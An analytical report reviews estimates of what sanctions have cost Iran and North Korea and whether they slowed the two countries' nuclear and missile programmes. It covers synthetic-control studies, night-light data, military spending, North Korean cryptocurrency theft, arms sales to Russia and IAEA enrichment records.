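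Gharehgozli (2017), in *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran*, was the first to use the method on these sanctions. She matched Iran to a mix of 13 countries on seven economic indicators for 1995–2010 and estimated that sanctions over 2011–2014 cut real GDP by more than 17 per cent. The largest drop came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil.

Ghomi (2021), in *Who is afraid of sanctions?*, used the same method with 2012 as the start. The gap reached 19.1 per cent of GDP in 2015. Two years after the sanctions ended, output was still more than 5 per cent below the synthetic path, according to the author's summary in Bourse & Bazaar's *Who are the Main Losers When Sanctions are Imposed?*

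Sanctions are probably the main cause of the loss in these years, although cheaper oil could explain part of Ghomi's peak. The price of oil fell by roughly 60 per cent in 2014. If the synthetic Iran depended less on oil than the real one, the fall would have hurt it less, and the difference would appear as a cost of sanctions. But Gharehgozli's estimate is nearly as large, and it stops in 2014, before most of the damage from cheap oil. Iran also made up much of the gap in 2016 and 2017, when oil was still far cheaper than in 2013.

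### The newspaper index

Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, argue that synthetic control suits Iran badly. Sanctions began with the revolution and have tightened and loosened ever since, so there is no period without sanctions to match, and it is unclear which countries Iran should be compared with. Laudati and Pesaran instead measured the intensity of sanctions in each quarter from 1989 to 2020 and compared it with Iran's growth.

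They counted articles about sanctions on Iran in four American and two British newspapers. They put news of new or tighter sanctions into one series and news of relief into another, and scaled each so that its highest value is 1. The index is the first series minus 0.4 times the second, a weight they estimated from the data. It peaks at the end of 2011. Its median over the whole period is 0.16 and its mean is 0.24.

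Their regression then relates Iran's growth to the index in the previous quarter, with controls for growth and other conditions in the rest of the world. In the long run, raising the index from 0 to 1 lowers growth by 3.1 percentage points a quarter. At the median intensity, the annual loss is

0.031 × 0.16 × 4 ≈ 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. Using the mean instead gives 3 points. Laudati and Pesaran prefer the lower figure because a few extreme quarters pull up the mean, and they conclude that Iran could have grown by 4–5 per cent a year instead of the actual 3 per cent. Their choice is cautious, since in a linear equation the average loss depends on the mean. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a loss of anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 points a year at the median intensity.

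The loss of 2 points a year is an average over three decades that include long spells of light sanctions, which is why it looks much smaller than Gharehgozli's 17 per cent. From 2012 to 2014, the index averaged 0.48. At that level, the same equation gives a loss of about 6 points a year, which leaves output about 16 per cent lower after three years. The two methods are very different, but they give nearly the same estimate for the period they share.

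The index could overstate the effect of sanctions because it measures how much journalists write about them. Journalists write more about sanctions when talks fail or war looks likely, and these events would scare investors even if no new sanctions followed. Laudati and Pesaran compared the index with the number of Iranian people, firms and vessels on the US Treasury's list, and found a correlation of only 0.38.

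They also calculated that an unexpected rise in the sanctions index in a single quarter accounts for only about 5 per cent of the unpredictability of Iran's growth a year later. This does not mean that sanctions caused 5 per cent of Iran's losses, because sanctions usually last for years. In the version published in 2023, they estimate that two years of sanctions can account for up to 60 per cent.

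### Why the estimates differ

Some later estimates are much higher. Zamani (2024), in *Does The Trillion-Dollar Cost of Sanctions Matter for Iranian Economic Development?*, used synthetic control to estimate a total loss of about $1.2 trillion for 2011–2022, or on average 23 per cent of what the economy could have produced. A report from the German advocacy group INSM (2026) includes a model estimate that lifting the EU's sanctions alone would eventually raise Iran's GDP by more than 80 per cent. The two percentages need a common base before they can be compared, because the first is a share of potential output and the second is a rise from a lower level. An 80 per cent rise is equivalent to a loss of about 44 per cent measured from the higher level.

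| Estimate | Period | Output below its level without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Laudati and Pesaran, equation applied to average intensity | 2012–2014 | about 16% |
| Gharehgozli | 2011–2014 | more than 17% |
| Ghomi | 2015, the peak | 19.1% |
| Zamani | average for 2011–2022 | about 23% |
| INSM, EU sanctions only | long run | about 44% |

INSM's figure is hard to believe as a forecast. The US law that kept large European banks away from Iran after the 2016 sanctions relief would give them the same reason to stay away if the EU acted alone. Zamani's average covers both the return of US sanctions in 2018 and the pandemic. Because the pandemic hit economies unevenly, the average is more likely to include the effects of shocks other than sanctions.

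The estimates also depend on the starting date. *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes* (Spruk, 2026) measures losses from 2006–2007, when Iran sped up enrichment and cut its cooperation with inspectors, several years before the heaviest sanctions. Spruk treats sanctions as one part of a wider confrontation that also scared off investors and weakened Iran's institutions. In his estimates, the gap between Iran and its synthetic version widens for nearly two decades, and the total loss is comparable to that of a civil war. A second method, which allows for hidden shocks common to many countries, gives smaller but still large and lasting losses.

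Spruk finds a widening gap and Ghomi a partial recovery after 2015, but they compare Iran with different baselines. Ghomi matches the synthetic Iran to the real one up to the start of the 2012 sanctions, so any damage from 2007 to 2011 is already part of the baseline. Spruk matches them only over 1996–2006, so he counts that damage as a loss. His weights also come from just eleven years, when oil prices rose sharply, and he has to assume that they still describe Iran almost two decades later. His estimate may be a fair measure of what Iran's whole foreign policy cost its economy, but sanctions caused only part of that loss.

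The effects of bad economic policy are harder to separate from those of sanctions. Farzanegan and Batmanghelidj argue that choosing donor countries with similarly weak governance before the sanctions reduces the problem. This works for weaknesses that stay the same. But if the government responds to sanctions by setting several exchange rates, and well-connected importers profit from the difference, the method counts the waste as a cost of sanctions. A column for the Economic Research Forum on Iran's shrinking middle class acknowledges that its synthetic-control estimates include such responses, and Laudati and Pesaran say the same about theirs. The estimates therefore describe Iran's losses under the government it had, which might have been smaller under a better one.

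### Redirected exports and poorer households

*Sanctions and export deflection* (Haidar 2017) tracks Iran's non-oil exporters from January 2006 to June 2011. After export sanctions in 2008, exporters redirected two-thirds of the affected goods to countries that had imposed no sanctions. Total non-oil exports rose, but the exporters were worse off because they had to cut prices to win new customers.

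A country's total exports can fail to reflect much of what sanctions cost it. Suppose a firm sells 100 carpets in Europe at $10 each, and each costs $8 to make. It earns $1,000 and keeps $200. If it then has to sell in a new market at $9, and sells 115 carpets there, it earns $1,035 but keeps only $115. Its export revenue has risen, but its profit has fallen by more than two-fifths.

Haidar's data end before the oil ban and before the United States threatened banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Redirecting carpets or plastics among many small buyers is also easier than finding a new buyer for a tanker of oil. His result is good evidence that some trade gets around partial sanctions on ordinary goods, but it doesn't apply directly to the 2012 measures.

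Ghomi studied which households bore the losses. The Iranian household survey covers 38,000 households but draws a new sample each year, so it does not track the same families over time. Ghomi instead estimated how many families crossed the poverty line by using characteristics that rarely change, such as the education of the head of the household. Between the last year before the 2012 sanctions and the last year before the nuclear deal, an estimated 6.4 to 10.2 per cent of households fell into poverty, while 3 to 6.7 per cent moved out of it. Young, rural and illiterate households and religious minorities were the most likely to become poor. Households with government jobs were largely unaffected.

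The loss thus fell mostly on people with no influence over the weapons programmes. Laudati and Pesaran also found that the number of secondary schools and teachers declined after sanctions tightened. Both results suggest that the government passed much of its loss on to others, although neither directly shows that the government spared the nuclear programme.

### Military spending

Sanctions can raise or lower military spending. They leave a government with less to spend on everything, but a government that feels more threatened may spend more on defence. Farzanegan (2023) calls these the income effect and the security effect. Estimates of which effect is stronger in Iran are the closest economists have come to measuring whether sanctions affect its weapons programmes.

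Dizaji and Farzanegan (2021), in *Do Sanctions Constrain Military Spending of Iran?*, used annual data from 1960 to 2017. Their model relates military spending in one year both to sanctions and to spending in earlier years, because armies can't shrink or grow overnight. In its simplest form, with M for the logarithm of military spending and S for the level of sanctions,

Mₜ = a + φMₜ₋₁ + βSₜ.

A step up in sanctions has an immediate effect of β. Each year's spending depends partly on the previous year's, so the effect builds up to β/(1 − φ). If β were −0.2 and φ were 0.5, spending would fall by about 18 per cent at first and 33 per cent in the long run.

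Dizaji and Farzanegan find a long-run fall of about 33 per cent for each step on their scale of sanctions. Only multilateral sanctions, in which other countries joined the United States, had a clear effect. When they presented the same study at a conference, they put the long-run fall from multilateral sanctions at about 77 per cent (Dizaji and Farzanegan, 2019).

The exact figure of 77 per cent deserves little weight. Iran faced heavy multilateral sanctions for only a few years of the period, so the estimate of their long-run effect is mostly extrapolation. The effect also remains when the model controls for GDP and oil income. Sanctions should reduce spending mainly by reducing income, so the remaining effect must have another cause. One possibility is the arms embargo. The Security Council banned sales of tanks, combat aircraft and warships to Iran from June 2010, so spending may have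 fallen partly because nobody would sell Iran weapons it could afford.

*The Effects of International Sanctions on Iran's military spending* (Farzanegan 2022) uses synthetic control, which compares Iran with a weighted average of other countries (the "synthetic Iran"). Iran's military spending in 2013–2015 was about $117 a head lower per year than the synthetic Iran's, or about $9 billion a year for a population of 77 million. The 2019 working paper puts the gap at $119, about 54 per cent of spending in 2012, which implies that Iran spent about $220 a head, or $17 billion, that year. Because the 54 per cent is the gap between the real and the synthetic Iran, actual spending fell by less than that if the synthetic Iran's spending grew after 2012.

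Even so, sanctions reduced military spending by a much larger percentage than they reduced the economy. The government evidently did not shield its armed forces as a whole, and the income effect was stronger than the security effect. This is the best economic evidence that sanctions on Iran affected more than civilians, and it counts against the assumption that a threatened state will always protect its military.

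Military spending is an imperfect measure of Iran's missile and enrichment work. Most armies spend heavily on pay, pensions and upkeep, and a government can cut these without cutting a missile project. Spending on missiles may even rise, because they are a cheap substitute for the aircraft that Iran could not buy. Laudati and Pesaran mention significant advances in missile technology among the unintended results of sanctions, though they did not test this. The Revolutionary Guards, which run the missile programme, also have income outside the defence budget. Laudati and Pesaran cite estimates that the Guards control 10–30 per cent of the economy. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, runs the enrichment plants, so figures for military spending may leave out enrichment entirely.

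Exchange rates also complicate these estimates. The rial lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar after the 2012 sanctions. For example, a budget of 300 rials is worth $30 at 10 rials to the dollar, but only $10 at 30. If statisticians convert at the market rate, military spending appears to fall sharply even though soldiers receive the same pay in rials. Imported parts, however, do cost three times as many rials.

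### How large a loss would constrain the programme

Iran has never published a full account of what its nuclear programme costs, so the table uses assumed annual costs, from a modest programme to a very expensive one. Zamani's figures imply that Iran's economy averaged about $335 billion a year after losses. Before the sanctions of the mid-2000s, Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day, according to Laudati and Pesaran. At an assumed price of $60 a barrel, exports at that level earn $150 million a day, while exports of 0.5 million barrels a day earn $30 million.

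| Assumed cost per year | Share of a $335 billion economy | Days of oil exports at 2.5 million barrels a day | Days at 0.5 million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.15% | 3 | 17 |
| $1 billion | 0.3% | 7 | 33 |
| $5 billion | 1.5% | 33 | 167 |

A programme costing $1 billion a year would take a week's oil income in normal times and about a month's under severe sanctions, so lost income alone can't make it unaffordable.

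Let R be the state's income, c the cost of the programme and t the largest share of all other spending that the leaders would give up before they cut the programme. They can then protect it fully until the loss of income exceeds

L = t(R − c).

If income is $60 billion, the programme costs $1 billion and leaders are willing to cut everything else by a quarter, the programme is safe up to a loss, L, of $14.75 billion. If the programme costs $5 billion instead, L falls only to $13.75 billion. If it costs $1 billion but leaders will cut everything else by only a tenth, L falls to $5.9 billion. For a programme this small, L depends far more on how much leaders will cut everything else than on what the programme costs.

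If income fell by a fifth and Iran's leaders cut the programme's budget by the same share, ten years of work would take twelve and a half. The estimated losses before 2015, 17–19 per cent of GDP, are close to a fifth, and state income probably fell further than GDP because it depended heavily on oil. The economic evidence is therefore compatible with a delay of a couple of years over a decade, but equally compatible with no delay if the leaders protected the programme.

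The financial measures may also have made the money Iran still earned harder to use. From February 2013, US law penalised foreign banks that let Iran take its oil earnings out of the buyer's country. An oil sale to India could still pay for Indian rice or medicine, but not easily for a machine tool from Germany. GDP estimates do not measure how often this restriction delayed the programme.

### Restored UN sanctions and the war

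Snapback restored the UN sanctions in late September 2025, and the present war with the United States began about five months later. Analysts could observe the restored sanctions without the war only in those months, when Iran was still dealing with the damage from the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. The synthetic-control estimates come from earlier years and can't simply be extended, because the method is supposed to exclude shocks like a large war.

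The UN sanctions probably added little to Iran's economic losses. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Back to Basics*, written after the June 2025 strikes and before snapback, notes that the UN measures focus on goods and services for the nuclear and missile programmes and do not directly target the economy. The US measures that deter oil buyers and banks had been in force since 2018. The EU's own sanctions, which returned alongside the UN ones, mattered less than in 2012 because Europe no longer bought much Iranian oil.

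The war and the naval blockade, by contrast, directly reduce the oil that Iran can ship. The share of Iran's losses attributed to sanctions depends partly on whether they are counted before or after the blockade. Suppose Iran would export 1.5 million barrels a day at $60 a barrel in peace and without sanctions, earning $90 million a day. Sanctions force it to offer a discount of $8 a barrel, and the blockade cuts exports to 0.5 million barrels a day. Its daily earnings fall by $64 million, to $26 million. If sanctions are counted first, they cost Iran $12 million and the blockade costs it $52 million. If the blockade is counted first, it costs $60 million and sanctions cost $4 million. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who claims that sanctions caused a particular share of Iran's losses in 2026 should say which order they used. In this example the blockade causes most of the loss in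 either order, and the US sanctions campaign of August 2026 would have affected few barrels.

### Pressure on a country that has to rebuild

The Center on Global Energy Policy argues that sanctions matter more since the strikes. Before the strikes, Iran had to consider whether it could afford to keep a programme it had already paid for. Now it has to find the money to replace billions of dollars' worth of equipment while its income is under pressure, and to buy some materials abroad because the strikes may have damaged its stores. One cargo of Iranian oil getting past the sanctions changes little, but a single shipment of carbon fibre, which is used in centrifuges, could shorten the rebuilding considerably.

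Suppose the old programme cost $1 billion a year to run, and Iran exported 2.5 million barrels of oil a day at $60 a barrel. The programme would have taken about 2 per cent of the year's oil income, a cost leaders could ignore. Now suppose that rebuilding costs $10 billion over five years on top of the running costs, and exports have fallen to 0.5 million barrels a day at the same price. The programme would need $3 billion a year out of $11 billion, or 27 per cent, and would compete directly with food imports and the repair of power stations.

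The argument is weaker if Iran does not rebuild everything. The engineers who designed the first plants can build the next ones with fewer mistakes, and a small hidden plant costs far less than a copy of the old ones. Any enriched uranium that survived the strikes would further reduce the work. The center itself says Iran probably still has some stock of materials for centrifuges. In these cases the total cost matters less than access to a few specialised imports, so controlling those goods is more valuable than cutting oil income again.

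The strikes may also have changed what the leaders are willing to give up. If they conclude that a nuclear weapon would have prevented the attack, the security effect grows. With a state income of $30 billion and a $3 billion programme, leaders willing to cut other spending by a quarter can absorb a further loss of $6.75 billion before the programme suffers. If the war has persuaded them to cut other spending by up to half, they can absorb $13.5 billion.

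## Estimates of what sanctions cost North Korea and how it replaced the income

North Korea has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s and no budget in actual amounts since the early 1980s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. Researchers therefore have to estimate the cost of sanctions from evidence gathered outside the country, whereas economists who study Iran can start from its national accounts and household surveys. The most detailed estimate is that the UN trade bans of 2016–17 cut North Korea's manufacturing output by about an eighth. The country has since found other income, mainly from stealing cryptocurrency and arming Russia, and this may now be worth more than the exports it lost.

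### Measuring an economy from outside

Economists estimate North Korea's exports by adding up the imports that its trading partners' customs officers record, such as Chinese purchases of coal. In these records, trade in the goods that the UN banned falls almost to zero after 2018. Some of that trade stopped, but some probably continued undeclared. Customs data don't include cargo transferred between ships at sea, secret arms deliveries, the wages of workers abroad or stolen money.

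The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates North Korea's economic growth every year using information from intelligence services, foreign trade agencies and the Ministry of Unification. Outsiders can't check most of this information, and some specialists think the results are too optimistic. The bank also values North Korean output largely at South Korean prices, so its growth rates are more useful than its totals.

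Satellite images of night-time light don't depend on any government's records. The sensor behind the most recent data passes over North Korea at about 1:30 in the morning. Kim, Kim and colleagues argue in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (2023) that most of the light at that hour comes from night-shift factories, because cities other than Pyongyang switch off their street lamps before midnight. The images reveal little about farms, shops or offices. A county may also look brighter simply because the state has sent it more electricity.

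### How much the trade bans cost

Kim and colleagues made use of the bans' unequal effect on different industries. By the end of 2017 the UN had banned almost all of North Korea's textile and clothing exports, but none of its leather goods. If sanctions caused the damage, lights should have dimmed more in counties with many textile mills than in counties with many tanneries.

The hard part was finding out what each county makes. A South Korean research institute had listed 2,960 companies that appeared in two state newspapers, with their locations and industries. Kim and colleagues gave more weight to firms that the newspapers mentioned more often, and calculated each county's exposure as

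Eₙ = Σ wₙⱼ Sⱼ,

where wₙⱼ is the weight of industry j in county n, and Sⱼ is the share of that industry's earlier exports that the UN banned. A county with 60 per cent textiles and 40 per cent leather has an exposure of about 0.6.

They then compared changes in brightness across 174 counties between 2013 and 2019. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, a county dimmed by about 2.9 per cent more. In Chinese counties of similar brightness, a 1 per cent change in light goes with a change of about 0.42 per cent in output, so the extra dimming implies a further loss of output of about 1.2 per cent. A nationwide shock, such as a change in economic policy, would produce this pattern only if it also hit the same industries hardest.

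Comparing counties can't measure the total loss, because even a county without sanctioned industries suffers when its customers elsewhere become poorer. The paper therefore estimates the total with a model in which counties trade with one another and with the rest of the world. In the model, the export and import bans together reduce manufacturing output by 12.9 per cent and real income from manufacturing by 15.3 per cent. The export bans alone reduce output by 6.4 per cent.

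The evidence is weaker for import bans than for export bans. Counties that relied on imported machinery and metals may already have been growing brighter before the sanctions, perhaps because a state plan favoured heavy industry. The import bans have no clear effect on these counties when measured from 2013, but a large one when measured from 2014. About half of the 12.9 per cent depends on these bans. Even the export result shrinks to about a third of its size after controlling for each county's brightness in 2015 and other local characteristics, although it stays statistically significant.

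The model also predicts individual counties badly. Where it predicts a loss 1 point larger in one county than in its neighbour, the actual loss is, on average, only about 0.2 points larger. Errors in the newspaper data could explain part of this, but the authors accept that the model may be wrong. The Bank of Korea's separate estimate, a 16.3 per cent fall in manufacturing from 2017 to 2019, is similar in size, though it includes the effects of every other cause of decline in those years.

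The 12.9 per cent figure also covers only manufacturing and electricity. The Bank of Korea estimated that manufacturing made up about 22 per cent of the economy in 2010, so the direct loss comes to about 3 per cent of GDP. The study excludes coal and iron-ore mining, which had earned much of the country's export income, so the loss to the whole economy was probably larger.

### Who bore the loss

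Kim and colleagues also bought data on market prices in six cities. Prices of goods under import bans rose by about 38 per cent on average, but not in Pyongyang, where most of the elite lives. The state may have sent scarce goods to the capital. The 38 per cent figure is rough because the data cover only eight such products.

Older satellite images fit the same account. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (Lee, 2016) uses night lights from 1992 to 2013 and an index that rises by one point when governments tighten a type of sanction and falls by one when they relax it. Each one-point rise widened the gap in brightness between Pyongyang and the rest of the country by 1.9 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent in terms of output. The index rose by 14 points between 2003 and 2010, which implies that the gap in output widened by roughly 8 per cent.

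With each further step in sanctions, the gap in night-time light between Sinuiju, a trading city on the Chinese border, and the rest of the country widened by more than 10 per cent, while traditional ports became darker. China did not enforce the sanctions in this period, and by 2013 it accounted for more than 80 per cent of North Korea's trade. Sanctions therefore moved a good deal of business towards China instead of ending it.

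Lee's index gives a travel restriction and a freeze on bank accounts the same weight, although they plainly differ in severity. A wider gap could also mean that Pyongyang grew brighter, the provinces grew darker, or both, so it is a poor measure of the country's total loss. In the journal version, *International isolation and regional inequality* (2018), Lee concludes more cautiously that sanctions "may" increase inequality. Still, two studies with different sensors, periods and methods suggest that the leaders can steer losses away from the places they value most. They could presumably protect a weapons programme in the same way.

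### The border closure of 2020

After North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 because of the pandemic, its recorded trade with China fell from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to about $0.5 billion in 2020, although the Security Council had added no sanctions since 2017. The closure probably stopped much of the smuggling too. Kim and colleagues' data end in 2019, so the closure doesn't affect their estimate.

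The Bank of Korea's growth estimates give a rough way to separate the two shocks. The Kathmandu Post's *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025) and The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) report the figures for 2022 to 2025. Figures for earlier years come from the bank's previous releases.

| Period | Conditions | Growth each year | Total change |
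|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Broad export bans, border open | −3.5%, −4.1%, +0.4% | −7% |
| 2020–2022 | Same bans, border mostly closed | −4.5%, −0.1%, −0.2% | −5% |
| 2023–2025 | Same bans, border reopening, arms trade with Russia | +3.1%, +3.7%, +3.5% | +11% |

North Korea's economy shrank by 11 per cent between 2016 and 2021, but it had shrunk by only 7 per cent before the border closed, so the whole decline should not be attributed to sanctions. Even the 7 per cent could understate or overstate their effect. The economy grew by 3.9 per cent in 2016 and might have kept growing without sanctions, in which case the true loss was larger. Bad harvests or poor planning could also have caused part of the decline. In January 2021 Kim Jong Un admitted that his economic plan had failed because of "external factors". Kim and colleagues take this as a reference to sanctions, but the border had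 been closed for a year by then, so the phrase could also refer to the closure.

North Korea's economy has recovered since 2023 while every UN resolution remained in force. In NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth*, a Bank of Korea official attributes much of the 2025 growth to Russia, because arms exports gave factories more work.

### Income from theft

North Korea kept importing after its recorded exports collapsed. In 2018 its recorded trade deficit equalled 58 per cent of its average annual exports before the sanctions, up from 18 per cent. It must have covered the deficit with reserves, undeclared exports, other income or credit. In the model of Kim and colleagues, manufacturing output falls by 22.0 per cent if the country has to balance its trade, compared with 12.9 per cent if it does not. Replacement income can therefore offset much of the damage from an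 export ban.

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send without a bank, usually on a public ledger. Investigators can see a theft on the ledger, but they have to infer who carried it out. The fullest official account of North Korea's thefts is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025; DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation). The team's eleven member governments took over sanctions monitoring after Russia ended the UN panel. The report's totals include only thefts that the team could attribute to North Korea with high certainty.

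Commercial firms that trace cryptocurrency publish their own figures for North Korean thefts. The Korea Times' *N. Korea ramps up cybertheft following $2.3 bil. crypto haul* (2025) and CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) report figures from two of these firms, Chainalysis and TRM Labs. *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (O'Kane, 2026) gives the State Department's total for 2025. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* gives the newest total.

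| Period | Estimated theft | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | at least $1.19 billion | Eleven governments | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis | CoinGeek |
| January–September 2025 | at least $1.65 billion | Eleven governments | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
| 2025 | more than $2 billion | US State Department | O'Kane |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis | The Korea Times |
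| January–June 2026 | $0.64 billion | TRM Labs | CoinGeek |
| 2026, including the Binance theft | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs | TRM Labs |

Most of the 2026 total comes from a single theft at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. It accounts for about half of the total that TRM Labs attributes to North Korea since 2017. Without it, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half the 2025 total. Most of the 2025 total also came from one exchange, Bybit, which lost about $1.4 billion. Changes in the annual total therefore mostly reflect whether a very large theft succeeded that year.

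The counts agree fairly well for recent years, but they are not fully independent. Chainalysis contributed to the governments' report, and the State Department got its figure by adding $400 million to the governments' total. The firms' totals differ more over longer periods. Chainalysis had counted about $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, while TRM Labs' figures imply about $5.4 billion.

North Korea denies these accusations. After the FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance theft, Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the claim absurd and a political provocation, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). The country's UN mission had earlier called the monitoring team illegal and its findings a fabrication, according to Particle's *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. The denials deserve consideration because the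 accusers are hostile governments and firms that sell tracing services. But North Korea has offered no alternative account of the thefts, and several governments and firms attribute the largest ones to the same group.

The amount stolen is also much larger than the amount North Korea can spend. About $3 billion of the Binance money is frozen, according to iProUP, which leaves about $3.4 billion. If middlemen kept a fifth of that, North Korea would receive $2.7 billion, and less if more freezes followed or prices fell before it could sell. But North Korea can spend some cryptocurrency without converting it. The monitoring team found that officials had used stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, in sales of military equipment and copper.

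North Korea also earns money from citizens who do IT work for foreign companies under false identities. The former UN panel cited an estimate that these workers bring in $250–600 million a year. The theft totals do not include their wages.

### Arms and soldiers for Russia

Estimates of income from Russia are less certain, because nobody outside the two governments knows the prices. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) reports quantities, citing one member government's estimate that North Korea shipped as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that works from public information, estimates that North Korea shipped 4.2–5.8 million shells and rockets between August 2023 and March 2025.

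At an assumed price of $500 to $1,500 a round, the research group's totals would be worth between $2.1 billion and $8.7 billion, or $1.3–5.2 billion a year. The highest estimate is four times the lowest, mainly because the assumed price varies threefold. Missiles and heavy guns would add to these sums, while old or faulty shells would reduce them.

Payments for soldiers are probably much smaller. North Korea sent more than 11,000 troops in late 2024, and an estimated 3,000 more by March 2025. South Korea's intelligence service has reported that each soldier earns about $2,000 a month. At that rate, 11,000 soldiers would earn about $260 million a year, most of which the state presumably keeps. These earnings count towards North Korea's national income but not its GDP, so the growth rates above leave them out. North Korea acknowledged the deployment in April 2025, but it denies the thefts.

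Russia has paid partly in kind. The monitoring team reports that it supplied air-defence systems, jamming equipment, refined oil far above the UN limit, and battlefield data that improved the guidance of North Korean missiles. The data helps the missile programme directly, whatever its dollar value. Russia also maintains correspondent banking relations with North Korea, which gives North Korea some of the access that FATF has asked states to cut off.

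### Comparison with the cost of the weapons

Published estimates of what the weapons cost are as rough as the estimates of income. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an advocacy group, has put North Korea's yearly nuclear spending at roughly $0.6–0.9 billion in recent years. It has assumed that the military takes about a third of national income and that nuclear weapons take about 6 per cent of military spending. For an economy of $30 billion, that gives $0.6 billion, but the estimate would double if the true nuclear share were 12 per cent.

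The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, which is funded by the South Korean state, estimated that 33 missiles North Korea launched in the first half of 2022 cost $400–650 million. This figure may overlap with the campaign group's, because some of the missiles are meant to carry nuclear warheads.

XYZ's *Korea Płn. przejęła dwie trzecie skradzionych kryptowalut* (2026) cites a UN panel's 2024 estimate that illicit cyber activity supplied about 40 per cent of the money for the weapons programmes. If all of the $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 had gone to weapons and made up 40 per cent of their funding, the programmes would have cost about $3 billion that year. This is several times the campaign group's figure, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong. Much of the stolen money probably went elsewhere.

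By most of these estimates, a year's theft could pay for a year of nuclear and missile work. Only part of that work has to be paid for in foreign currency, because the state pays its engineers and soldiers in its own currency. If the programmes cost $2 billion a year and imports made up a fifth of that, they would need $400 million in foreign currency.

But money is fungible, so tracing stolen coins to a weapons supplier doesn't show that the weapons depended on the theft. Suppose the state steals $1 billion and spends it all on missile parts. If it would otherwise have bought the parts with income from coal, the theft has in effect paid for whatever the coal money now buys, perhaps fuel or luxury goods.

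The effect on the weapons programme depends on how much income the state lost overall. The formula used for Iran, L = t(R − c), also gives the largest net loss North Korea's programme could absorb without cuts. Here R is foreign income, c is the foreign currency the programme needs, and t is the largest share of other foreign spending that leaders would give up to protect it. Suppose R is $4 billion, c is $0.4 billion and t is a quarter, so that L is $0.9 billion. If sanctions take away $2.6 billion and new income replaces $2 billion of it, the net loss is $0.6 billion and the programme is safe. If new income replaces only $1 billion, the net loss is $1.6 billion and the leaders have to cut the programme. But if they would give up three quarters of other foreign spending, the programme could survive the whole $2.6 billion loss without any theft.

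### Whether exclusion from banks led to theft

Sanctions may have pushed North Korea towards theft by closing off its lawful income, but the dates support this only in part. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, a month before the first broad UN restrictions on coal and iron. The monitoring team dates the specialised unit for stealing cryptocurrency to 2016–17, after other units had robbed banks. The harshest export bans came only in the second half of 2017. Financial measures had been in force for much longer, so exclusion from banking could still have been a motive. The price of bitcoin also rose more than tenfold in 2017, which would have made stealing it more attractive even without sanctions.

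Iran has capable hackers and has faced both FATF countermeasures and US secondary sanctions, but nobody attributes thefts on North Korea's scale to it. Financial exclusion is therefore not enough to turn a state to large-scale theft. The comparison is only partial, though, because Iran could still sell oil and so had less need to steal.

North Korea began to earn money from Russia in late 2023. If it stole only to fill a gap in its budget, it should then have stolen less, but the recorded total stolen rose in 2025 and again in 2026. This suggests that North Korea steals whatever it can, though a couple of very large thefts account for the increase. The number of attempts would be better evidence than the sums. Chainalysis counted fewer attacks in 2025 than before, but against larger targets, which could mean either that North Korea needed less money or that it chose its targets better.

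Internal North Korean orders or budgets would be more convincing evidence that sanctions led to the thefts, especially if they showed planners raising theft targets soon after a new ban, but no such documents are public. Exclusion from banks probably made cryptocurrency a more attractive target than other assets, because it can be transferred without a correspondent account. Exclusion is less likely to have made North Korea willing to steal, since American officials were already accusing it of forging dollar bills in the 1990s.

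## Inspection, satellite and test records of the two programmes

Counts of what the weapons programmes built are more direct evidence of whether they slowed than estimates of lost income, which can't settle the question because leaders can make others bear the loss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, weighed Iran's uranium and counted its centrifuges until June 2025. For North Korea, outsiders rely on satellite images, seismometers and radar.

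Both programmes grew enormously under sanctions. Iran's clear slowdowns coincide with the 2015 deal, sabotage, air strikes and its own decisions to hold back, while its output did not drop after the financial measures of 2011–12. Financial measures could still have slowed the programmes gradually and steadily, since such an effect is hard to detect in records of this kind.

### Iran from 2006 to 2025

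| Date | Sanctions at the time | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | First UN asset freezes a month away | Two cascades of 164, and a few smaller groups | Below 5% | 34 kg of uranium gas fed in so far that autumn |
| November 2013 | Central bank, SWIFT and oil measures all in force | 19,138 installed, about 10,000 enriching | 20% | About 4,840 kg at up to 5%, 133 kg at up to 20% |
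| February 2017 | Most nuclear-related sanctions lifted | 5,060 at Natanz; 1,044 at Fordow, not enriching uranium | 3.67% | 101.7 kg |
| May 2021 | US secondary sanctions and FATF countermeasures restored | 5,234 enriching at Natanz in November 2020 | 60% | 3,241 kg, including 2.4 kg at 60% |
| June 2025 | Same, with UN sanctions not yet restored | More than 20,000 installed | 60% | 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg at 60% |

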